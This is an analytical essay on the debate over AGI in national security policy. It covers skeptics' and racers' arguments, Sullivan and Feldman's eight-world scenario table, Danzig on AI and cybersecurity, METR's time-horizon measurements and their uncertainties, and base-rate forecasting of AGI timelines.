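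The philosopher John Haugeland said in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". Lindsay thinks this is still true, because language models have nothing to lose and can't make meaningful moral or institutional commitments. He describes war as a destructive form of bargaining between people who are resolved to kill and die. In his view, a machine can make some of the killing easier without taking over the bargaining.

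To show where automation stops, Lindsay uses the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a standard military account of decision-making. Sensors already collect more data than anyone could read, automated weapons can act quickly and precisely at a distance, and AI can now use statistical prediction to fill in missing data. But all these steps depend on judgement, by which he means the goals, values and preferences that guide the whole loop. He says judgement remains "as much a human function as it was in the Bronze Age".

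Lindsay concludes that automated warfare must depend even more on people. A program might estimate that a truck is probably carrying missiles, but someone still has to decide whether destroying it is worth the risk of killing the people beside it or widening the war. If the program finds a thousand such trucks a day instead of ten, officers have many more of these decisions to make and may have less time for each.

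He adds that AI relies on institutions, whereas wars take place in what international relations scholars call anarchy, where no higher authority can enforce the rules. AI also needs land, labour and capital. So a country can't expect its army to fight better just because it has a better model.

This is a strong reply to the idea that AGI could win wars by itself, but it is less convincing when a person supplies the goals and judgement and the machine does the rest. A government that has already decided to disable a rival's power grid needs software only to find a way in. RAND's "wonder weapon" is such a case, and so is the "malicious mentor", since a terrorist brings his own goals. Lindsay gives good reasons to expect slow change in how armies command and fight, but fewer to expect it in hacking or in the spread of weapons expertise.

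Lindsay also accuses people who make predictions about AGI of contradicting themselves. His main example is Henry Kissinger's last book, written with Eric Schmidt, Craig Mundie and Eleanor Runde. The book calls AI "a key determinant of order in the world" and also "an unselectively destabilizing force". It predicts that leaders will be unable to trust their best intelligence, and also that machines will kill with little uncertainty. Lindsay cites the logical rule that anything follows from a contradiction, and suggests that this is why AGI can seem to justify any policy. This is a fair criticism of a book that predicts both order and chaos. But an analyst who says that AGI might bring either one is uncertain rather than inconsistent, and the same is true of Mitre's list of five problems.

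Much of Lindsay's essay is about motives. AI companies profit from the belief that AGI is near, and contractors and procurement offices benefit from the fear that China or Russia will get it first. The companies' support for safety rules may also be self-interested, since rules make it harder for new firms to compete. He compares this to debates about cyber threats, in which people exaggerated the risk of catastrophic cyberwar and neglected the more common problem of espionage. These incentives are a good reason to check the companies' claims, but they don't show that the claims are false.

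One skeptic, who studies how China develops technology and writes for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubts that a lead in AI would give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage". Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the phrase, using it to mean a technological lead sufficient for "complete world domination".

### The costs of the chase

In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025), the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz and the researcher Lauren Kahn argue that a country that organises its policy around reaching AGI first will neglect the AI it already has and fall behind a rival that doesn't. Their argument doesn't require AGI to be impossible. They say there is "no doubt" that AI is very powerful, and they allow that AGI might one day exist.

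Skeptics think the idea of a race to AGI misdescribes the competition. A race needs a finish line, and AI researchers don't agree on where this one is. It also needs a prize that the winner can keep, and the history of technology has few examples. Volta invented the first battery in 1799 and Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s, but most homes didn't get power outlets until many years later, and no single country or company captured the market. Nicolaus Otto built his combustion engine in Germany in 1876, but the most prominent early leader in cars was Ford, an American company that succeeded through better production rather than better engines.

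Horowitz gave another reason to expect no final winner in an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are We Ready?* series. He argued that the American lead in stealth aircraft lasted because stealth was expensive, complicated and useful only to militaries, so few others were working on it. AI has enormous commercial uses, so companies will keep investing and overtaking one another. A country that falls behind can therefore catch up, and Horowitz expects "a marathon rather than a sprint". He adds that professionals talk about adoption rather than model size, which fits the work on military innovation that Mitre cited.

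Horowitz and Kahn show that AGI had caught Washington's attention. In September 2024, Senator Richard Blumenthal told a hearing that AGI was "here and now" and that the latest predictions put it one to three years away. In July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill requiring the Pentagon to set up an AGI steering committee, a requirement Congress later adopted. They also cite the USCC's proposal for a crash AGI programme. They say China is investing in AGI too, but that its AI Plus strategy sets dates for adoption, with widespread use in particular industries by 2027 and AI as part of the country's basic infrastructure by 2030.

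Horowitz and Kahn argue that the government should train public employees to use AI and teach them about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine more than its accuracy warrants. It should also modernise its computers and data, which will probably take billions of dollars in procurement, especially at the Pentagon, and give university researchers more computing power through the National AI Research Resource, a shared federal programme. Horowitz and Kahn expect early gains in logistics, maintenance and acquisition paperwork. They think government could also show private firms how to get past the pilot stage, since one industry survey found that 88 percent of AI pilots never reach production.

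Some of their technical claims reflect the summer of 2025, when OpenAI had just released GPT-5 to a lukewarm reception. They wrote that the best language models still had many of the weaknesses that models had in 2022, including shallow reasoning, a lack of long-term memory and hallucinations. The claim about shallow reasoning is much harder to defend now that models have nearly perfect scores on the original ARC puzzles. The claim about memory holds up better. Astra did much worse on the newer ARC games when the test deleted its reasoning after each move, so engineers may have worked around the weakness without fixing it.

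The economic argument would hold even if all of those weaknesses disappeared, since an army that can't get a model onto its own networks gains nothing from a better one. But Horowitz and Kahn don't name an adoption programme that lost money or staff because officials were chasing AGI. They also concede that many policies serve both adoption and the pursuit of AGI. Spending on chips, research and electricity helps a country use today's AI and brings more advanced systems closer. They say officials shouldn't stop thinking about AGI, but they oppose pursuing it "at the expense of near-term adoption". A Manhattan-style programme might do that, but Mitre's plan to give military users the best available models looks a lot like what Horowitz and Kahn propose.

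CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), from a Washington defence think tank, praised the White House for leaving AGI out of its AI Action Plan. The paper calls the term arbitrary and irrelevant to the core questions of AI policy. Schmidt, who had co-written a strategy for superintelligence, also wrote an op-ed arguing that Americans should stop obsessing over AGI, according to Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* calls on the West to give up an "innovation-only mindset" and focus on deploying AI in ways people trust, with safety evaluation and worker protections. It cites surveys in which Chinese citizens are far more willing than Western publics to accept AI. Rapid adoption therefore depends on trust, so a government that neglected safety to move faster might end up moving more slowly.

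Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) set Horowitz and Kahn's argument beside a remark by Jensen Huang that China is "nanoseconds behind" the United States in AI. If he is right, a sprint is unlikely to give the United States a lasting lead. But Huang's company wants to sell chips in China, and his estimate suits that aim.

Lindsay cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that investment in American data centres will reach $3 trillion by 2029, and fears that much of it depends on faith in AGI. If that faith fails, investors could retreat quickly and set off a financial crisis, at a time when the United States may also face a confrontation over Taiwan. He thinks such a crisis could be worse for global security than any explosion of machine intelligence. He also warns that officers could lose the habit of reading and thinking for themselves, and that governments could start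 wars because they expect AI to win them quickly. Like the instability that worries Mitre, these dangers follow from what people believe about AGI and do not require it to exist.

Horowitz's more recent writing has moved further from the question of when AGI might arrive. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum directing national security agencies to adopt AI faster. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz (2026) each discuss who controls military AI and who answers for its use, but neither discusses AGI timelines. Horowitz welcomes the memorandum's emphasis on human responsibility but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out.

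He also asks how the United States benefits from losing the technology and talent of one of the world's leading AI companies. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The dispute supports his view that access to the best models doesn't guarantee their adoption, because the model already existed but the government and the company couldn't agree on how it could be used.

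## The case for planning across several futures

Senior officials don't agree on what they are planning for. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, interviewed national security leaders and found enough technical uncertainty to allow "radically different, and often incompatible" pictures of the security landscape. Some analysts respond by looking for policies that would still make sense if their best guess about AI turned out to be wrong.

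### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman (2026) argue in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a January essay in *Foreign Affairs*, that confident advice about AI usually rests on unstated assumptions. Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, and Feldman built AI systems for the government before he went to law school.

They want strategists to state their answers to three questions. One is whether AI will progress to superintelligence or stay "bounded and jagged". They describe superintelligence as AI that far outpaces humans and keeps improving itself. Bounded AI hits limits, at least for a while. Jagged AI may excel at mathematics or coding but struggle with judgement or physical work.

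Another question is how easily rivals can copy a breakthrough. They might steal a model's weights, the internal numbers that training produces, or use distillation, which means training a cheaper model to imitate a better one. Catching up is easy if these methods are enough, but hard if a rival also needs the chips, data and experienced engineers behind the model.

The third question is whether China is racing to the frontier or concentrating on adoption because it believes it can imitate American advances later. The three questions have two possible answers each, which gives eight possible worlds.

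| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | Main advice to Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within reach | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project; tighten export controls; manage shared risks with China |
| 2 | Within reach | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead, pace development for safety, share selectively with allies |
| 3 | Within reach | Easy | Racing | Race defensively and build resilience against AI-enabled threats |
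| 4 | Within reach | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences, or consider holding back |
| 5 | Out of reach for now | Hard | Racing | Fund long-term industrial policy and spread AI quickly at home and abroad |
| 6 | Out of reach for now | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead for safety and broad prosperity |
| 7 | Out of reach for now | Easy | Racing | Make the spread of American AI a core part of foreign policy |
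| 8 | Out of reach for now | Easy | Not racing | Compete on deployment, as countries did over 5G |

In World 1 the advice resembles Aschenbrenner's. Sullivan and Feldman say Washington might have to mobilise public money and private laboratories under wartime-style secrecy, perhaps using the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president regulate industry for national defence. It would have to choose between one closely guarded project and several competing ones, which might get results faster. It would also harden data centres and model weights against theft and sabotage. But they would also make talks with China about loss of control central to policy. They think the two countries could plausibly agree to limit development, but the agreement would be fragile because it would be hard to verify and either side could gain by cheating.

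If copying is easy and the other two answers stay the same, the advice is quite different. In World 3, a single national champion adds little security because rivals would soon copy whatever it built. Private investors might also withdraw as their profits disappeared. Washington would put much more effort into protecting computer networks, infrastructure and public health. It would still want to stay at the frontier, because falling behind even briefly could leave it exposed.

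World 7 also removes superintelligence. There the United States would compete to get its systems into other countries before China. The Development Finance Corporation, a federal body that funds projects abroad, would help American and allied firms build data centres and networks. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that Washington might even release safe versions of key systems openly, and they warn that export controls could sometimes do more harm than good.

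The table's main dividing line is superintelligence, so AGI has no clear place in it. A system that programs as well as the best humans but can't keep improving itself would apparently belong in the bottom half, even though it could cause several of the problems on Mitre's list. An official who concluded that superintelligence was far off would be wrong to relax about AGI. An earlier RAND report also uses eight scenarios, but all of them assume that someone develops AGI. They differ in whether its development and ownership are centralised.

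Some of the eight worlds also look less stable than others. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence while China was holding back, Beijing would start racing "overnight", so World 2 could turn into World 1. American policy can also affect which world emerges, since tighter export controls may make it harder for China to catch up.

### What follows if scaling holds

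In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal, who runs the digital policy programme at the Council on Foreign Relations, begins by asking whether the gains from compute scaling will continue. If they do, he thinks superintelligence could arrive in three to five years and transform the strategic landscape. He doesn't assume they will, because progress may require new kinds of models and may run into unexpected bottlenecks.

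Segal describes the current distribution of AI power as bipolar. As of May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing performance in clusters of AI chips, and China had 15 percent. Middle powers such as Japan, India and the European Union hope to specialise in one part of the industry and benefit from spreading AI through their economies. Whether this works depends on how the technology develops. Segal thinks the middle powers will never catch up if leading models keep needing huge amounts of energy, chips and capital and can also speed up their own improvement.

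Companies also get more attention in his analysis than in the table of eight worlds. The US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Like Mitre, he worries that a breakthrough in a private laboratory could surprise the government. A company that reached superintelligence might even be able to seize power.

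Segal recommends that Washington build strong relations with AI firms, keep regulation friendly to innovation and avoid politicising the relationship. This would be reasonable whether or not scaling keeps producing more capable AI. But this advice doesn't settle who should prevail when the government and a firm disagree, as the Pentagon and Anthropic did over the uses of Claude, and Segal acknowledges that who should govern AI is still an open question.

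### Danzig on urgency without AGI

Richard Danzig, who was Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton and sits on RAND's board, thinks waiting for AGI is dangerous. In *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security* (2025), he warned officials that they urgently needed to prepare for AI's effects on cybersecurity. He explained his reasoning in a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. He calls AI "spiky", meaning it advances quickly at some tasks and slowly at others. He doesn't expect AGI to arrive like the Messiah and sweep everything else away, and he thinks the Pentagon uses that expectation partly to excuse its passivity.

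Danzig's main example is the contest between cyber attack and defence. Suppose the American and Chinese navies use software with the same hidden flaw, and a new AI model can find it. The navy that uses the model first can fix its own systems and perhaps plant a way into its rival's, which might deter an attack. Danzig calls this advantage "significant but perishable", because most of it is gone once the other navy has used a similar model. If the American navy takes a year to approve the model for its networks and the Chinese navy takes a month, it won't help much that an American company built it.

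This argument applies in all eight worlds, and later events have strengthened it. According to the Atlantic Council's *Mythos, not the Iran war, is the most significant geopolitical warning*, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could reportedly find and exploit thousands of unknown software flaws on its own. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) reports that experts convened by the US National Academies wanted better software, faster responses to threats and more shared threat intelligence. A government could do all of this without taking a position on AGI.

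It is less clear how much a lead in cyber would matter in a war. Sulmeyer (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. He identifies three characteristics that have confined most of them to tactical uses, and expects AI to change each to a different degree. Finding flaws faster may therefore not make cyberattacks decisive. But a navy would still want to fix its software before an opponent found the flaws, so this objection weakens Danzig's advice less than it weakens a plan to win a war by hacking.

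Danzig supports his case against waiting with a story from the 1990s, when he wanted to vaccinate some troops against anthrax. Some members of the Joint Staff preferred to wait for a vaccine that would work against every biological threat, but the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg told them that this was a fantasy. Danzig also recalls that after the invention of nuclear weapons some people wrongly thought strong conventional forces were no longer necessary. That example supports both sides, though, because nuclear weapons also transformed strategy, and a government that had attended only to its conventional forces would have made a serious mistake too.

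Teddy Collins, who helped write President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, worried in the same interview that officials think about AI too narrowly. They had often told him that they understood its importance, then described a well-defined process that it might speed up by 30 percent in 18 months. He found this narrowness more common than excessive faith in AGI. Danzig agreed that it was a problem and said the military tends to use new technology to make slight improvements to what it already does.

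He is only partly a skeptic. He accepts that AI might improve itself so quickly that a small lead would grow, and he can't imagine leaving superintelligence in company leaders' private hands. He wants governments to work out now how they would control it, before a crisis forces them to. Most skeptics wouldn't ask officials to settle a question about superintelligence in advance.

### Does this set priorities?

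A strategy for eight futures can easily grow to include every possible policy. Sullivan and Feldman try to avoid this by asking policymakers to choose a base case, the world they think most likely, and test every proposal against it. They also advise policymakers to limit the worst outcomes in the most dangerous worlds, even unlikely ones, and to consider which policies could be reversed later. Under their plan, the National Security Council would test policy against each world, while intelligence agencies would watch for changes in the pace of progress, the speed of copying and Chinese investment.

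But choosing a base case brings the original disagreement back. An official who chooses World 1 and one who chooses World 7 will disagree about export controls for much the same reasons as before. Sullivan and Feldman ask officials to think in probabilities but don't supply any, and without them nobody can say how much to spend preparing for World 1 if it is unlikely. Keeping eight plans ready would also take a lot of limited staff time.

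Reversibility is a useful guide when planning for several futures. In the PBS interview *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S. & the AI Race* (2026), Sullivan called computing power the most important ingredient in AI's future and criticised the Trump administration for letting China buy advanced chips. Yet he considered it "totally credible" that rivals could follow each breakthrough quickly, in which case chip controls would achieve less. His position makes sense if he is hedging, because a government can loosen an export control later but can't easily recover chips that firms have already sold.

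The same test gives a less clear answer about open models. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, which is a good reason to wait. But in World 7 waiting may be hard to reverse too, since countries that build their services on Chinese models might never switch.

Some measures are much easier to justify because they would matter in most futures. Sullivan and Feldman think this is true of computing power, energy, talent and basic research. RAND argues that risk management would matter in each of the five AI races it describes: developing AGI, applying AI to military power, adopting it in the economy, dominating the global market and handling large-scale dangers. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) reject an all-out race and propose making AI systems and industry more resilient, partly to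 deter AI-fuelled conflict. Their strategy is a hedge, but it commits a government to a choice that Aschenbrenner would oppose.

Making assumptions explicit can also help even when it doesn't settle the argument. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND crisis exercises in which participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Simulations are only rough evidence about real crises, but these support the claim that people who seem to disagree about policy may be imagining different futures.

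People who agree about the future may still want different things. The economics writer Sebastian Mallaby says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* (2026) that Washington is trying to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these goals conflict. Officials could agree that they were in World 5 and still argue about how much to regulate AI companies.

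### What the two camps reply

Many AGI-concerned analysts would accept most of this. Chorev and Predd say that leaders need to be ready to adapt their plans this decade, and possibly within the current presidential term, whether they are "bullish or bearish" about AI. The stronger objection comes from racers, who argue that waiting for signals could mean acting too late. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, so a government that began building only when AI was visibly improving itself might have no time left. Sullivan and Feldman can answer that officials following their method would prepare for World 1 even if it isn't their base case. But racers will reasonably ask whether a partial mobilisation would accomplish anything if only a full mobilisation could win the contest.

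The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes a related complaint about skeptics in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, and that analysts can give some risks low priority by calling them "speculative." A planner who chose World 8 and forgot about the others would be making the second mistake. This criticism applies less to Danzig, though his preference for the present could lead a busy department to make that mistake too.

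Skeptics object that the top half of the table gets too much attention. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, agrees with Horowitz and Kahn that the contest has no finish line and that adoption matters more than inventing first. It claims that China's lag at the frontier has shrunk from over a year to two or three months despite export controls. Lindsay's complaint that AGI can seem to justify any policy also applies here, because an official who wants a crash programme can always point to World 1. Sullivan and Feldman would presumably reply that the official must then defend three specific claims about the world, which is harder than invoking AGI in general.

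The two-to-three-month figure, if it is right, is evidence that catching up is easy, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is out of reach. A planner who accepted it might move from World 1 to World 3, where Sullivan and Feldman still recommend high spending at the frontier, along with much more spending on defences. To justify a policy based mainly on adoption, the skeptic also has to persuade the planner that AI progress will level off.

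## Capability trends against the record of overhyped technologies

The two camps use different methods to forecast whether AI progress will level off. AGI-concerned analysts mostly take some measure of what AI can do, plot it over several years and extend the line. AGI-skeptical analysts more often look at what became of earlier technologies that came with similar promises, or at what AI has changed in the economy so far. A critic told the commentator Richard Hanania that several measures of capability show rapid exponential growth, and that extending them gives very short timelines. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania says that people who regard AI as a normal technology "prefer to look at market indicators".

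Some security writers rely instead on the predictions of company leaders. In *Forecasting Factors That Will Either Hinder Or Accelerate AI Progress*, Gettel (2026) cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, whose predicted dates mostly fall within about four years. He notes their commercial incentives but still infers a "growing consensus" that AGI could emerge this decade, though the predictions of four company leaders are weak evidence of a consensus.

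### What METR's time horizon measures

The trend that analysts cite most comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do without human help. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives each task to an AI agent six times and fits a curve for each model showing how the chance of success falls as tasks take humans longer. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success.

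A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, since agents usually finish several times faster than people do. It also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR first put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

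| Model | Release | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks that January. A correction in March lowered recent models' values by up to 20 percent. GPT-5 scored 137 minutes on the old tasks and 214 on the new ones. The model was the same both times, so the gap shows how much a measured horizon depends on the tasks used.

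METR originally estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months. On the new tasks, it estimated that they had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months using METR's 80 percent horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five. Four months is a reasonable middle figure for recent years.

Extrapolators also expect growth to continue because developers keep buying more computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. But some of the recent gains may be temporary. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or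 2027. Since 2024 developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. While reinforcement learning used a small share of the compute budget, a company could multiply the compute it spent on it many times without spending much more overall. Once reinforcement learning takes a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

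METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its test has too few tasks that long. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already imprecise, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Understanding AI, a newsletter, quotes METR's David Rein calling that measurement "extremely noisy."

Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026), accounted for failed human attempts and for tasks that no human had finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

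Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether each doubling of the time horizon is equally hard. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was so much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models made the first jump in roughly 2023 and 2024, so some of the steep rise in the time-horizon chart in those years may be due more to the tasks than to the models.

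METR fits an exponential curve because it matched the data up to March 2025 better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity by a fixed date. It rejects an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because it has seen no slowing. But it notes that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, and that tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The data therefore show a planner only that models hadn't visibly reached a ceiling, not whether one exists.

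METR released an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. It added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

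### From sixteen hours to a working month

Starting from a 16-hour horizon in spring 2026, AI would need about 3.4 doublings to do a task that takes a person a full working month, or about 167 hours. If horizons double every four months, that would take about 14 months, until mid-2027. If they double every seven months, it would take about 24 months, until spring 2028.

If the starting point is off by a factor of 2.3, the date shifts by 1.2 doublings, or five to eight months in either direction. Someone who thinks AGI is due soon and someone who thinks governments have a decade can't both be right about this chart. They disagree about whether an AI that can do a month's work on METR's tasks could also do a month's work in an office, and arguing about the chart's slope won't resolve that.

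METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from most jobs. The tasks come with clear instructions, and a computer can usually score the results, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check. METR also says its two-hour task is closer to two hours of a new hire's time, because someone new to a project needs much longer than a colleague who knows it well. Its follow-up work found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

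The best evidence on real work comes from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported how often its agents completed its own researchers' tasks. From March to October, success rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

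Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to dispute extrapolations of AI progress. He calculates that agents at OpenAI reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. At Google, the figure is about nine minutes. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He adds that the task length at which OpenAI's agents reach 80 percent success grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from the chart.

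Both sides can find support in OpenAI's figures. Fitting METR's kind of curve to the four success rates puts the 50 percent horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, well within the range of estimates for METR's chart, though the fit is rough because it has only two points for each month. On the same curves, the 80 percent horizon barely grows, from about 13 minutes to 16, which is close to Naam's figure. METR reports that the two horizons have followed very similar trends on its own tasks, so it expects reliability to catch up, but OpenAI's data gives some reason to doubt that it will.

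Which horizon matters depends on the job. A hacker who can try a hundred times and see at once which attempt worked may need a success rate much lower than 50 percent, while a logistics officer who can't easily check the program's answer needs one above 80 percent. An analyst who worries mainly about RAND's "wonder weapon" in cyberspace can reasonably watch the 50 percent horizon, and one who studies how armies adopt technology can watch the 80 percent horizon.

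A constant gap between tests and real work would only delay the working-month milestone. If real work is 33 times harder, that adds about five doublings. The milestone would then arrive in early 2029 at the faster pace and early 2031 at the slower one, both within ten years. The skeptic's case requires the gap to widen, as Naam says it is doing, or some skills not to follow the trend at all. There is some evidence for both. Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that none of them, including the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear speed-up on several measures since 2024, but warns that it may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify.

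### What past technologies suggest

The other way to forecast is to start from a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster draws a base rate. Someone who wants to know whether a new bridge will run over budget can check how often earlier bridges did. This method appeals to skeptics because it doesn't require anyone to understand AI or trust the people selling it. The history of security policy includes several technologies that fell short of expectations.

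In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years trying to develop machine intelligence. DARPA promised the Army a vehicle that could drive itself, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the Navy a system to help manage battles. The program ended in 1993 without achieving machine intelligence. Driverless vehicles came later than promised. No entrant finished DARPA's 2004 desert race for them, but five finished the 2005 race.

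The revolution in military affairs was a more successful idea. After the 1991 Gulf War, American strategists argued that networks of sensors and precision weapons would transform combat. Admiral William Owens, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his book on the subject *Lifting the Fog of War*. In 2003 American-led forces took Baghdad in about three weeks, then spent years fighting insurgents whom their sensors often couldn't tell from civilians. The Army's showcase programme, a family of networked vehicles called Future Combat Systems, cost roughly $18 billion before the Pentagon cancelled it in 2009. Precision weapons worked and spread, but the new technology didn't remove the uncertainty of war. Aschenbrenner's case for a decisive lead in AI begins with the Gulf War, so a skeptic can say that the United States has already tried to turn that victory into a permanent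 advantage.

Warnings of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" date from the early 1990s. In October 2012 Leon Panetta, then the defence secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours, and in 2017 the NotPetya malware caused damage that the White House estimated at around $10 billion. Both attacks did serious harm, but far less than Panetta had described.

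Kannegieter compares the fear of losing an AGI race with the red scares and with the domino theory, which helped lead the United States into Vietnam by holding that if one country fell to communism, its neighbours would follow. Both are cases of officials exaggerating a threat, so they are better evidence of how governments behave under pressure than of whether a technology works.

Doubters have been badly wrong too. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and the first atomic bomb exploded 12 years later. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, told a Senate committee that an accurate intercontinental missile with a nuclear warhead was a very long way off. The Soviet Union tested a missile with that range in August 1957. On September 20, 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic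 bomb, the CIA estimated that the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953.

Aschenbrenner's own reference class is the list of things skeptics once said deep learning would never do. He concludes that you should "never bet against deep learning". Kannegieter replies that the list leaves out problems deep learning hasn't solved, such as made-up answers.

### Choosing the class

Estimates based on past technologies depend heavily on which cases are counted. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed estimating the chance of success in the next case by adding one to the number of past successes, then dividing by the number of cases plus two. Counting only the three disappointments as failures gives 20 percent, while counting only the three cases in which doubters were wrong gives 80 percent. All six together give 50 percent. The lists are worthless as samples because people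 remember these cases for their striking outcomes and rarely keep track of ordinary predictions that came roughly true.

A less arbitrary class is the years in which researchers have tried to build general AI and failed. There have been 70 since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, and the same rule then gives about a 12 percent chance of success in the next ten years. But one could argue that serious attempts began only in 2012, when deep learning took off, because earlier researchers lacked the computing power to succeed. Counting from then gives 14 years of failure and a 40 percent chance. A skeptic and a believer could both use this method honestly and reach estimates that differ by more than a factor of three, because they disagree about when the effort began.

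Neither number is based on evidence about how good the models have become. A forecaster can combine the base rate with that evidence by starting with the base rate and asking how much likelier the recent evidence would be if AGI were near than if it weren't. For example, a starting probability of 10 percent is odds of one to nine. If the evidence is nine times likelier if AGI arrives within ten years than if it doesn't, the odds become nine to nine, a probability of 50 percent.

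| Starting probability | Evidence 3 times likelier if AGI is near | Evidence 9 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 6 percent | 16 percent |
| 10 percent | 25 percent | 50 percent |
| 40 percent | 67 percent | 86 percent |

A likelihood ratio of nine would be right if METR's time horizons had a 90 percent chance of climbing as they did if AGI is near, and a 10 percent chance if it isn't. A skeptic can dispute the second figure. If developers can train models to do well on almost any test with checkable answers, the horizons might have had a 60 percent chance of climbing this way even with AGI far off. The ratio would then fall to 1.5, and a 10 percent starting probability that AGI is near would rise only to 14 percent. The evidence from OpenAI's real tasks therefore matters more than another benchmark record, because success on messy work is much harder to explain if AGI is far away.

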